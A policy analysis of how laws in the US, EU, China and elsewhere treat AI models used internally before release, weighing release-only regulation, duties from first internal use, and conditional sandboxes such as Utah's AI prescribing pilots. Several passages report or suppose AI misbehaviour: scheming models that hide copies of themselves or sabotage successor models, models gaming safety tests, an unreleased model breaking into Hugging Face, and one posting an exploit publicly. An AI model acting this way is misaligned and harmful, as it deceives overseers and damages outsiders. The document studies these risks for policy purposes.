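No mandatory federal scheme is in force, but the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme. The evaluations would look for scheming and loss of control, which could arise in-house as easily as after release. Kwon and Casper think the duty to take part arguably covers a company that trains a model solely to automate its own research, provided this counts as use "in interstate or foreign commerce". But because the bill's ban does not apply to models kept in-house, a company could ignore the duty for years, and officials might find out only if a whistleblower came forward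 or the company eventually released the model.

### Three gaps and an early review

Kwon and Casper compared the California and New York laws, the federal bill and the European Union's rules, and found the same three gaps in all of them. Their scope is unclear, assessments happen at fixed points while models keep changing, and regulators don't have enough information to know what companies are running. The comparison dates from January 2026, when California's law had only just taken effect, so it covers the wording of the laws and does not assess how companies have behaved under them.

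Neither state's law defines "extensive" internal use, which is Kwon and Casper's main complaint about scope. This matters less than they suggest, because the word appears only once in each law, in the item on reviewing risk assessments before a decision. The duties to manage risk from internal use and to send summaries to the state apply whether or not the use is extensive. A bigger problem may be that neither law defines "internal use". A company could argue that testing a model or studying its weights is development, and leave that work out of its summaries.

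Kwon and Casper illustrate the problem with fixed assessments by describing a model that a company assesses in January. In February, engineers fine-tune it daily on company data and connect it to new tools, and by March it may be able to do much more. But each change is small, and under both state laws the company's own framework determines when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. The EU's Code of Practice is better designed for this because it ties new evaluations to events such as an increase in computing power or access to more tools, though the provider still judges whether a change is material.

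The three-month interval between summaries is also longer than some models spend in-house. Mythos Preview went from staff use to outside partners in six weeks, so a model's internal-only use could start and end between two summaries.

Officials' lack of information is the hardest gap to close. California and New York will receive summaries without the underlying evaluation data, and Kwon and Casper find that neither law provides an independent way to check them. Incident reports cover only failures, so they don't give officials a picture of normal operation that might help them notice a worrying change. In the EU, signatories to the Code have to provide a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. By contrast, American nuclear regulators have inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets,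 but Kwon and Casper point out that other high-risk industries combine confidentiality with inspection.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has published a more recent assessment of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls the law "a critical first step" whose purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check the claims. According to the report, California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which companies would probably use in-house first. Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic and the state office that receives the summaries.

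SB 53's provisions for verification are weak. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and the attorney general can sue, but the statute does not expressly give either the right to test a model or demand the data behind a summary. Carnegie's call for stronger evaluation supports Kwon and Casper's criticism on this point.

The public will not be able to judge the results for some time. The office's annual reports begin in January 2027 and will contain anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. They do not have to cover the summaries on internal use.

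### China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

China has a broader exclusion for internal models than South Korea, Japan or the United Kingdom. Article 2 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the exemption covers internal deployment as well as research. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses to manage risks throughout the life of models trained with very large amounts of computing, but it defines an AI developer as a business that develops and provides AI, which suggests that a purely internal model falls outside it. Japan's AI promotion act of 2025 covers research and development and lets the government investigate harmful cases and issue guidance, but it contains no penalties. The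 United Kingdom appears to have no general AI statute. Its AI Security Institute tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers, so a company can decline to share a model.

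## The case for regulating at release and leaving research free

Some lawmakers, scientists and investors think developers should have few or no AI-specific duties until outsiders can use a model, but they don't all want the same law. European lawmakers impose duties on developers once a product is on the market or in service. Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, mostly wants to punish people who use AI to do harm. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, the firm's head of AI policy, Perault (2025), writes that governments have long "regulated technology based on how it's used, not how it's made". The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it stands to gain if lawmakers agree.

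### Freedom of science

European lawmakers exempted research from the AI Act because, according to recital 25, the Act should respect freedom of science. The reasoning is that researchers who need an official's permission for each experiment will run fewer of them, and that officials would gain influence over which questions scientists ask. Even a full exclusion may not satisfy scientists. Kostov (2026) observes that the exemption can look insufficient because it covers only research done for the "sole purpose" of science.

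But scientific freedom does not exempt researchers from safety law. The same recital requires them to follow recognised ethical standards and other EU law, and a doctor may not test a drug on a patient without consent merely because the trial is good science. Scientific freedom is a much stronger argument for exempting a university laboratory that studies how a model works than for exempting a company whose unreleased model writes its production code.

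### Harm begins with exposure

Perault compares AI to a hammer. The law holds people liable for attacking others with hammers, but lawmakers don't write special rules for making hammers. Perault also cites the internet, where engineers were free to build on the basic protocols and anyone who used them to break the law was liable. By the same reasoning, a model that no outsider can reach has no customers to mislead, so regulation need not apply until it has customers.

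A research exemption also would not make a developer immune from other law. Fraud and discrimination remain illegal when committed with AI, and a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* argues that AI should not be a "liability shield". An employee who used an unreleased model to steal data would commit the same crime as one who used ordinary software. If the model damaged another company's computers, that company could sue the developer for negligence.

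The best answer to the charge that an exemption leaves the public unprotected is that general law still applies, but general law mostly works after the damage is done. Victims have to discover who harmed them, which is difficult when nobody outside the developer knows that the model exists. Many crimes also require intent, and when a model breaks into a computer without instructions, there may be no person who intended it. Damages are little help if the harm is larger than the company can pay.

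The hammer comparison also assumes that a tool stays where its maker left it, but the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face break-in harmed an outside company before any customer could use it. Perault's history leaves out new drugs, experimental aircraft and other products that the law regulates before sale.

### Duties before anyone knows what the system can do

Supporters of a release rule also argue that lawmakers cannot write sensible duties for something that is still changing. A speaker on a16z's podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?* argues that lawmakers can tell what to regulate only "once the risks emerge and are known". Rules on development also have to describe the system being developed, but the speaker says that AI has no single definition and that earlier attempts to define it now look silly because the technology has moved on. A law that describes harmful uses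 would avoid this problem.

A developer may not know whether a half-trained model will be able to write a working cyberattack, and an assessment of today's checkpoint may not hold for next month's. California and New York use training computation as a threshold, which is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

However, a developer can meet duties to secure a model's weights, restrict network access and report break-ins without knowing what the model will become. The argument is much stronger against a duty to predict all of a model's harms before training ends. Waiting for risks to emerge works only if the first serious accident is small enough to learn from. Even a16z's roadmap suggests that a federal office could test models for national-security capabilities, including the ability to evade human control. Officials would learn more from such tests if they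 could run them before release.

### Research on models without safeguards

Safety researchers sometimes need a model that no responsible company would sell, such as a helpful-only version or a model organism trained to deceive. A law that required full safeguards from the first checkpoint would prevent experiments on either. A badly designed reporting duty could also make the most thorough testers look the least safe. California and New York limit that problem by excluding from their reporting duties any deception that occurs in tests designed to elicit it.

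The argument supports permitting these experiments but gives little reason to leave them uncontrolled. A thief or malicious employee would most want the version without safeguards. A regulator could allow researchers to remove safeguards while requiring them to keep the model isolated and limit who can use it. Needing to remove safeguards for experiments also doesn't justify leaving them off when a company's engineers use the same model for everyday coding. A research exemption does little for safety researchers at universities, who can study an unreleased model only if its developer agrees to share it.

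### What compliance costs small developers

Perault argues that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to comply with a complicated law, while a start-up cannot. Rules on development would therefore protect the biggest companies from competition. In *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) raise a similar concern about the AI Act's effect on small research centres. They fear that paperwork will delay some projects until their questions are out of date, and that researchers will choose safe topics over important ones.

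Researchers routinely post code and models online with their papers, and Wernick and Meding (2025) warn in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that this could make them liable under the Act. The release rule itself causes this problem, because publishing a model is a way of releasing it. A doctoral student who posts a small model could take on duties that a company avoids by keeping a far more powerful one to itself. Open-source developers therefore need relief at release as well as before it. The a16z roadmap would help them by exempting less powerful models from its proposed disclosure rules.

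Perault gives no figures for costs or delays under an AI law, and neither do Bizzaro and Napolitano. Reliable figures would be hard to produce so soon, since California's law is less than a year old and New York's has not taken effect. Both states reserve most duties for large developers, and New York exempts academic research, so the burden on small groups there should be slight. There is much better evidence from medicine in the European Union, which imposed strict rules on academic medical research two decades ago.

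### The Clinical Trials Directive as a test

The EU adopted its Clinical Trials Directive in 2001, and member states had to apply it from May 2004. It required researchers to obtain an ethical review and official authorisation before enrolling patients, and to report later changes and final results (Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles, *The Clinical Trials Directive*, 2006). A university comparing two old drugs came under the same law as a company testing a new one. Before the directive, researchers in Germany only had to notify the authorities of a trial.

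The Directive almost certainly made academic trials slower and more expensive. The main survey, EFGCP's EU-funded *Impact on Clinical Research of European Legislation* (2009), compared 2003 with 2007 using answers from drug regulators, ethics committees, companies and non-commercial sponsors (the universities, charities and similar bodies that take responsibility for a trial). For these sponsors, the work of dealing with regulators rose by at least 89%. The time between finishing a trial's plan and enrolling the first patient rose by at least 34 days, or 24%.

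Other estimates are higher. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2012)369* (2012) reported that administrative costs for non-commercial sponsors had risen by 98% and the average delay in launching any trial by 90%, to 152 days. In Britain, two researchers at a cancer charity interviewed senior staff at eight cancer trial units, all of which reported much higher costs, according to PharmaTimes' *EU Directive weighs heavily on UK academic cancer trials*. Many of these figures come from people who had to do the extra work and disliked it, and the EFGCP survey had a low response rate, but all the figures suggest that the burden on trials grew.

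It is harder to tell whether the Directive reduced the number of academic trials. *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive* (Hartmann, 2012) counts applications in six large countries from 2001 to 2009 and compares three-year averages before and after each country changed its law. *Effect of European Clinical Trials Directive on academic drug trials in Denmark* (Berendt, Hakansson and colleagues, 2008) reviews applications to the Danish regulator for alternate years from 1993 to 2006. *Clinical research in Finland in 2002 and 2007* gives the Finnish regulator's counts. McMahon, Conway and colleagues (2009), who wanted lighter rules for academics, cite the records of a large European cancer research network in *The Unintended Consequences of Clinical Trials Regulations*.

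| Academic or non-commercial trials | Before | After | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 592 a year | 256 a year | Hartmann |
| France | 310 a year | 247 a year | Hartmann |
| Italy | 153 a year | 260 a year | Hartmann |
| Finland | About 90 in 2002 | About 40 in 2010 | *Clinical research in Finland in 2002 and 2007* |
| Denmark | Steady decline from 1993 | Same decline, no visible change after 2004 | Berendt and colleagues |
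| European cancer network, new trials | 38 in 2001 | 7 in 2005 | McMahon and colleagues |
| Applications across the EU | 2003 level | About 25% lower in 2007, not statistically significant | EFGCP |

The British and Italian figures moved in opposite directions under the same Directive, so national policy must have mattered a great deal. Italy waived fees for academic sponsors and put a 5% levy on drug companies' promotional budgets to fund independent research. Hartmann attributes part of Britain's decline to the way its National Health Service managed research. Danish universities had been running units since 1999 that helped academics meet the required standard. Outsourcing-Pharma's *EU's Clinical Trial Directive 'put no brake on trials'* (2008) reported that this help was free. The Danish researchers thought the help could explain why Denmark had avoided the decline seen in Austria, but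 their data end only two years after the change and could have missed a slower effect.

The cancer network's collapse is less clear evidence than it looks. EFGCP reports 23 new studies for 2003, so a large part of the drop from 38 came before the May 2004 deadline. Preparation for the new rules may have caused some of that early drop, but the Directive is unlikely to explain all of it.

The critics have better evidence from Italy, where a 2009 national decree set minimum insurance requirements for trials. Many institutions began to limit how many trials their staff could start. The number of academic trials then fell for the first time after eight years of growth.

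The Commission's best-known figure is a 25% fall in all trial applications between 2007 and 2011. That period began three years after the Directive took effect, and Hartmann shows that the number of new trials had risen from 3,969 in 2005 to 5,028 in 2007. Prescrire (2013), an independent French drug bulletin, objected that the Commission should have taken worldwide trends into account. But Hartmann reports that applications in North America and Asia grew by more than 5% a year over the decade, so there was no worldwide slump. The Commission wrote that it "would be wrong" to blame the Directive alone. Some research may have left Europe because of its rules, and some because patients and staff were cheaper elsewhere.

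Researchers also seem to have changed the kinds of studies they did. *Academic treatment optimization studies in oncology and internal medicine* cites German figures for studies that try to make better use of existing childhood cancer treatments. The number of open studies fell from 33 in 2002 to 2 in 2017, while patient registries multiplied. EFGCP noticed that companies were doing more observational studies, possibly to escape the Directive. AI developers might likewise choose projects that a new law did not cover, or describe their projects so that it did not apply.

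The benefit to patients in return is uncertain. Most of EFGCP's respondents saw no significant improvement in safety or data quality, but the survey was not designed to measure either. The European Commission credited the Directive with important improvements in both but was less satisfied with some individual requirements. According to its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2012), compulsory insurance and annual safety reports cost about €223 million a year, while only about 0.025% of participants received compensation, averaging €3,000 to €6,000 each.

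The Commission considered excluding non-commercial sponsors from the law altogether, which would have saved about €75 million a year. It objected that patients in their trials would lose protection under EU law, and that unreliable academic results could mislead doctors. It proposed lighter rules for trials of medicines already approved for sale, because such trials add little to the risk of ordinary treatment.

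The cost argument is therefore a good reason not to give every developer the same duties. Between 2003 and 2007, companies' trial applications rose by 11% while those of non-commercial sponsors fell or stayed flat, much as Perault would predict for large and small AI developers. But experience in Denmark and Italy suggests that governments can offset much of the burden with practical help and money. None of this evidence supports exempting a frontier developer that can easily afford to comply.

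### Help for foreign rivals

The last argument is that a country that regulates alone could lose ground in AI to its rivals. In its recommendations for the US government's AI plan, a16z wrote that policy will determine whether the most important AI is built in the United States or "by a foreign adversary like China". The firm's podcast adds that uncertainty about regulation discourages open-source releases and pushes researchers towards Chinese models. In December 2025, President Trump made a similar case in an executive order that threatened to withhold federal funds from states that regulate AI. The order described state laws as a threat to America's "global AI dominance", according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*.

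China's rules on generative AI exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so if American developers had to wait for a licence before each large training run, Chinese competitors could use the time to catch up. A duty to report incidents or protect weights would delay American developers far less. Protecting weights might even preserve an American lead, since a rival that steals an unreleased model avoids the cost of developing one.

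Competition is also a weak reason for regulating at release rather than during research. Release rules delay sales and add costs too, and a16z complains that regulation discourages companies from releasing open-source models. If foreign competition were decisive, it would count against the release rules this camp accepts as well as the research rules it opposes.

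## The case for regulating powerful models from their first internal use

Those who would start legal duties at first internal use believe that a model can endanger outsiders before they can use it, contrary to the assumption behind the release rule. Writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models in private as well as public releases. Much of the detailed argument comes from Apollo Research and METR, which both test AI models and would probably have a larger role under a law requiring earlier outside tests.

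### Risks to people who never use the model

According to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), testing just before sale suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users, but a powerful AI model can also endanger people who never use it. Testing just before release is too late to stop theft or misuse by staff, or to catch a model that pursues goals nobody gave it, possibly even during training.

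METR adds that training is harder to undo than use. A company can stop misuse by customers by closing public access, and misuse by staff by ending internal use, but the weights are still worth stealing afterward. A duty to protect weights would therefore have to start before first internal use.

METR also compares powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, whose developers must take strong security measures long before deployment. The comparison is less helpful for deciding when other duties should start, because a deadly virus is dangerous from its first day in the laboratory, while an early checkpoint may not be capable of anything dangerous. METR asks for this level of security only from developers of models that could automate AI research or build advanced bioweapons.

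### Fewer safeguards, wider access and higher stakes

Stix and colleagues identify three ways in which an internal model may differ from the version on sale. It may have weaker safeguards, because staff start using it before anyone has fully tested it and discover its abilities as they work. It may have wider access, including permission to change the company's code and run commands on its computers, and it may take instructions from other AI systems without a person reading every exchange. The company may also use it for higher-stakes work, especially AI research.

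A hidden flaw in a customer's chatbot gives the customer a bad answer, but the same flaw in a model that can edit training code may damage every model the company trains afterwards.

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues conceded that there was no public evidence on whether companies used their internal systems with minimal scrutiny. Some evidence has appeared since. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models were "operating with reduced safeguards" during the internal tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

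OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure how well the models could hack, so its case supports strict isolation during tests but is weaker evidence about everyday internal use. Chan and Manning's remark is broader, but it does not show how common the problem is at any one company.

Outsiders can't easily check a company's claims about a model it uses internally. In spring 2026, Anthropic seemed to claim that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that almost nothing was public about the survey behind this figure, and that the model was much better than anything outsiders could use for comparison. METR also objects on principle to companies developing dangerous models in secret, because this puts the public at risk without their knowledge or consent.

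METR concedes that secrecy gives a model some protection, presumably because thieves are less likely to try to steal a model they have never heard of. That is a reason to tell the government about a model confidentially before announcing it publicly. Doing so would also help with the shortage of information that Kwon and Casper found in every law they compared.

Stix and colleagues also worry that secrecy could let a company gain enormous economic and political power before anyone outside noticed. In their most extreme scenario, a small group of insiders uses the company's models to stage a coup. This is the most speculative part of the case, but safety tests would do little to prevent such a coup, because a model that works properly could still follow the insiders' instructions.

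### Models that help build their successors

The most distinctive argument for early regulation concerns AI research done by AI. A company uses one model to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next. The new model is better at this work, so the company uses it to help build a third. If each round is faster than the last, people have less time to check its results.

A flaw could also pass from one model to the next. Stix and colleagues are most concerned about "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to work normally. Such a model could hide copies of itself on the company's computers or corrupt the training of later models. Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* calls this corruption of later models "successor sabotage" and treats it as a future danger.

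If sabotage happened, a check at release could easily miss it. The regulator would examine only the third model, but the first did the tampering and might never have been released. This is the best reason to start duties at internal use, though its urgency depends on how much AI research the models already do.

The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next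 year.

These estimates are very uncertain. They ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. People also still do essential work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

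A large gain in staff productivity can produce a much smaller gain in AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 blog post, explains why. Engineering is only part of the labour, and researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. The post therefore estimates a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. METR's higher figure is more persuasive because it comes from measured results, but it covers one company and mostly tasks with clear answers.

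The assessment also showed how much outsiders depend on a company's own account. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

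METR learned all this without any legal power, which is a fair point in favor of voluntary arrangements. But Anthropic decided what METR could publish, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers. Bot Mutiny notes that, midway through the visit, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A regulator with a right to see the evidence would not depend on the company's permission.

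### Brinton's proposal to use only released models

*If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton, November 2026) proposes that AI companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Brinton thinks the delay before release hides progress from the public and needlessly intensifies the race between companies. Companies could still sell their models under the rule, and Brinton expects the United States to keep its lead over China. Brinton admits that the rule would not slow AI development enough by itself.

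Brinton illustrates the size of the delay with a METR chart of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on benchmark results. From late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of its best public one by about 5 points on average. The gap was 5.4 points allowing for the weeks when Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Fable 5, and 4.5 by another method. The chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so the average leaves out any earlier use by smaller teams and may understate the real gap. The index is also only a rough guide to danger, because it measures ability.

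In 2026, the rule would have required Anthropic either to keep Mythos Preview out of its AI research for more than three months or to release it sooner. Anthropic could not have used Model 2, which it does not plan to release, for any such research.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, similarly proposes that no model be allowed to help build its successor until it has been public for at least 90 days. Patel, a podcaster, expects the gap between internal and public models to widen without such a rule. As progress speeds up, a delay of the same length leaves public models further behind. Preparing a model for release also takes effort that a company could put into building the next one, and future models may be worth more to the company than current sales.

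One objection is that Brinton's rule could push companies to release models before they are ready. Safety testing would delay a company's research as well as the release, so managers would have a new reason to cut the tests short. Some of the more than two dozen people who spoke to Mills feared that their companies' unreleased models were too unsafe to release. Under the rule, a company could not use such a model for research without releasing it.

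Patel replies that nobody would have to release anything, and that companies should take the time they need to build safeguards. If a company can't trust a model with the public, Patel argues, it certainly shouldn't trust the model to build a more powerful one. Patel thinks the problems a company must solve to make a model safe for the public are only some of those it must solve before letting the model build a successor.

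Patel's reply is convincing if the fear is that the model itself will misbehave, but less so if the fear is that strangers will misuse it. A model could reliably assist a small, vetted research team and still be too good at hacking to be safe in criminals' hands. The reply also does not remove the commercial pressure to release early.

Outsiders might learn less from a released model than Brinton and Patel hope. Patel would let Anthropic use Mythos for research once Fable, the version with extra safeguards, was public. The public version could refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up. Outsiders could not then test the ability that worries Patel most. The rule would also need an exception for testing and studying unreleased models, and companies might describe ordinary development work as a test.

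### What the duties would be, and who would escape them

A law could instead regulate internal use directly, which would put less pressure on companies to release their models. Stix and colleagues recommend testing a model for scheming before staff use it, restricting who may use it and for what, and creating a board to oversee those decisions. Companies would also share safety information with selected government agencies and draw up emergency plans with them. Stix and colleagues address these recommendations to companies and leave open where the law should step in. Acharya and Delaney want the US government to evaluate more internal systems and give companies intelligence about likely attackers. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, calls voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting and "greater visibility into internal deployments".

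Critics may reasonably doubt that officials could judge an unfinished model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model's good test scores may only mean that it has learned to game the tests. An official who had to decide this question before granting a licence would be partly guessing.

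But regulators can find weaknesses in a company's evidence before they can measure the risk themselves. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, it criticised the size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. Cotra's own remedy is to publish the evidence about risk so that researchers can develop proper standards. Starting testing duties when staff begin to rely on a model would also help, because officials could examine that version instead of every checkpoint. METR would require tests for dangerous capabilities before "widespread internal usage" at the latest, which leaves some room for early experiments by a few researchers.

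A badly chosen threshold could still catch harmless research. If the threshold is based on training computation, an interpretability experiment on a frontier model falls under much the same rules as using that model as a company-wide coding agent. METR's focus on dangerous abilities is more precise, though a developer may not know that a model has them until the developer has tested for them.

Stix and colleagues would exempt small, specialised systems, which they consider unlikely to cause severe harm in most cases. Because the exemption depends on the system rather than its owner, it would cover most academic work without a special clause for universities. They mention one exception, the models that companies use to monitor more powerful ones. Such a monitor may be small, but if it fails, nobody may notice what the larger model is doing. Brinton's rule would also have little effect on most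 university researchers, because the frontier models they use are generally ones that companies have already released.

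## The case for exemptions with conditions and an end date

Supporters of a controlled exemption want to let researchers run experiments that existing rules would block, but they acknowledge that some of these experiments could hurt people outside the laboratory.

Supporters' best argument for attaching conditions and an end date is that lawmakers don't yet know what the right rules are. If a legislature writes a permanent exclusion too broadly, the mistake lasts until it passes another law. A twelve-month exemption lapses unless the company, which has most of the evidence, makes a case for renewing it. Officials also learn from each experiment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives this as the main reason for the state's AI pilots, which show officials whether and how a rule needs updating.

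Several governments already run or plan schemes of this kind. The schemes are mainly for products on their way to market, but their terms show how a controlled exemption can work in practice.

### Europe's sandboxes and real-world tests

In a European AI sandbox, a company and a national authority agree on a written plan for developing and testing a system before it goes on the market or into service. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, a copy of the amended text, authorities may not fine a company under the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The protection also covers other laws, such as privacy law, if the authorities responsible for those laws helped supervise the project. The company is still liable for damage to third parties, and the authority can suspend or stop the tests if there is no way to reduce a significant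 risk.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* adds that applicants should get a decision within three months and that small companies normally pay nothing. It sets no maximum length for a project. The authority writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence of compliance, but the public sees that report only if both sides agree.

The sandbox's protection from fines is of limited use to a company testing in a laboratory, because most of the Act's duties do not apply at that stage. The company mostly gets advice. Article 59 provides a more tangible benefit by letting participants reuse personal data collected for other purposes if they are building certain systems in the public interest.

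The Act also lets a company test a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, on real people before showing that it meets the Act's requirements. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the company must submit a plan, register the test and, with an exception for some police uses, obtain informed consent under Article 61. Participants can withdraw at any time. A test may last six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. The company must report serious incidents, and inspectors may arrive unannounced.

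If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law provides otherwise. This protects companies from delays, but an understaffed authority may approve tests it has never reviewed.

Article 60 also requires that people can reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides. That is a sensible condition for a hiring tool, whose ranking a manager can ignore, but it would be much harder to meet with an AI agent that acts on live computers. For example, when the early version of Mythos Preview posted its exploit on public websites, Anthropic could not make sure that nobody had copied it.

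Europe has little experience with AI sandboxes. In April 2026, Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* reported that only Spain had a working one, with 12 high-risk systems in it. The Spanish authority had used what it learned to write guidelines for other companies. Marcelin warned that some national authorities will have more resources than others, and that companies might choose the least strict sandbox. The 2026 amendments gave countries another year, until August 2027, to open a sandbox. On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed on a recommendation that sets out common principles for sandboxes in general, including procedures for ending harmful experiments, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

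### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further than the EU in letting AI do work that the law reserves for people. Its AI office can relax a state rule for one company and one product if the agency responsible for the rule also signs the agreement. The relief lasts up to 12 months and can be extended at most twice, by 12 months each time. The office can end it at any time for any reason. Companies report monthly, the office must audit them, and the agreements are public.

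Utah's first agreements were modest. In December 2024, ElizaChat, which makes a mental-health app for teenagers, got 30 days to correct any conversation that became therapy requiring a licence (Digital Policy Alert, *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*). Later agreements let AI renew prescriptions that a doctor had written. In October 2026, Utah approved a system from Nolla Health that writes new prescriptions for acne.

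Nolla's system may treat only mild acne, with topical medicines from an approved list. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports three stages of supervision. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

These numbers are small. If physicians found no serious errors in 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. If they found none in 500, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. That is probably tolerable for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using. Utah's office says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, and it has excluded controlled substances and emergency care from its prescribing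 pilots.

Nolla's 12 months begin when customers can first use the system, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Laws the agreement does not waive still apply. The clause preserving users' legal remedies mentions only physical harm, but under the office's broader general guidance, patients keep their malpractice claims, a licensed physician's name is on every prescription, and companies must carry insurance or show that they can cover claims.

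An earlier pilot gives some idea of whether such conditions work. In it, Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Once the system has passed its supervised stage, it can send renewals straight to a pharmacy, and physicians review a random sample of about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In an April 2026 letter, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which state officials sent the next day.

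The pilot appears to have continued, but on stricter terms. Under the original agreement, Doctronic could leave the supervised stage after 250 prescriptions across all drugs, so the system might have begun renewing some drugs alone before physicians had checked much of its work on them. Doctronic must now complete 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs. The office also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache medicines, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The medical board has since set up a working group that comments on new proposals.

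This is good evidence that officials can correct a conditional exemption without waiting for a new law. It is weaker evidence of safety, because there have been so few pilots that the absence of a known disaster proves little. Utah's office also has a duty to foster innovation, which might make it reluctant to end a pilot it has promoted. There appears to be no public count of the applicants it has refused or the patients its pilots have harmed, and no reported case of a company being removed.

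### Texas and the SANDBOX Act

Texas created a broader sandbox in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. Applicants describe their system, assess its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how they would deal with harm. They can then test it for up to 36 months without certain state licences or permits, and the state may extend this for good cause. The Act's bans, such as the one on building AI to encourage suicide, still apply. The state can remove a company whose system poses an undue risk to the public.

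Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let companies ask the White House's science and technology office to waive or modify federal regulations that hold back an AI product. The agency that enforces a regulation would have a limited time to object. A waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it for a total of up to ten years. Large language models have been commercial products for less than ten years, so this end date would do little to make anyone reconsider the waiver.

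| Scheme | What it relaxes | Entry conditions | Reports | Duration | Liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU sandbox | Fines, if the company follows the plan | Plan agreed with the authority | Exit report; authority's annual report | Set for each project | Company liable for damage |
| EU real-world testing | Proof of compliance before use on people | Approved plan, registration, consent | Serious incidents and final results | 6 months, plus 6 | Company liable for damage |
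| Utah | Named state rules | Expert review and an agreement signed by the regulator | Monthly | 12 months, with up to two extensions | Patients keep their claims; insurance or self-insurance |
| Texas | State licences and other waived rules | Impact assessment and plan for reducing harm | Quarterly | 36 months, extendable | State may not punish breaches of waived rules |
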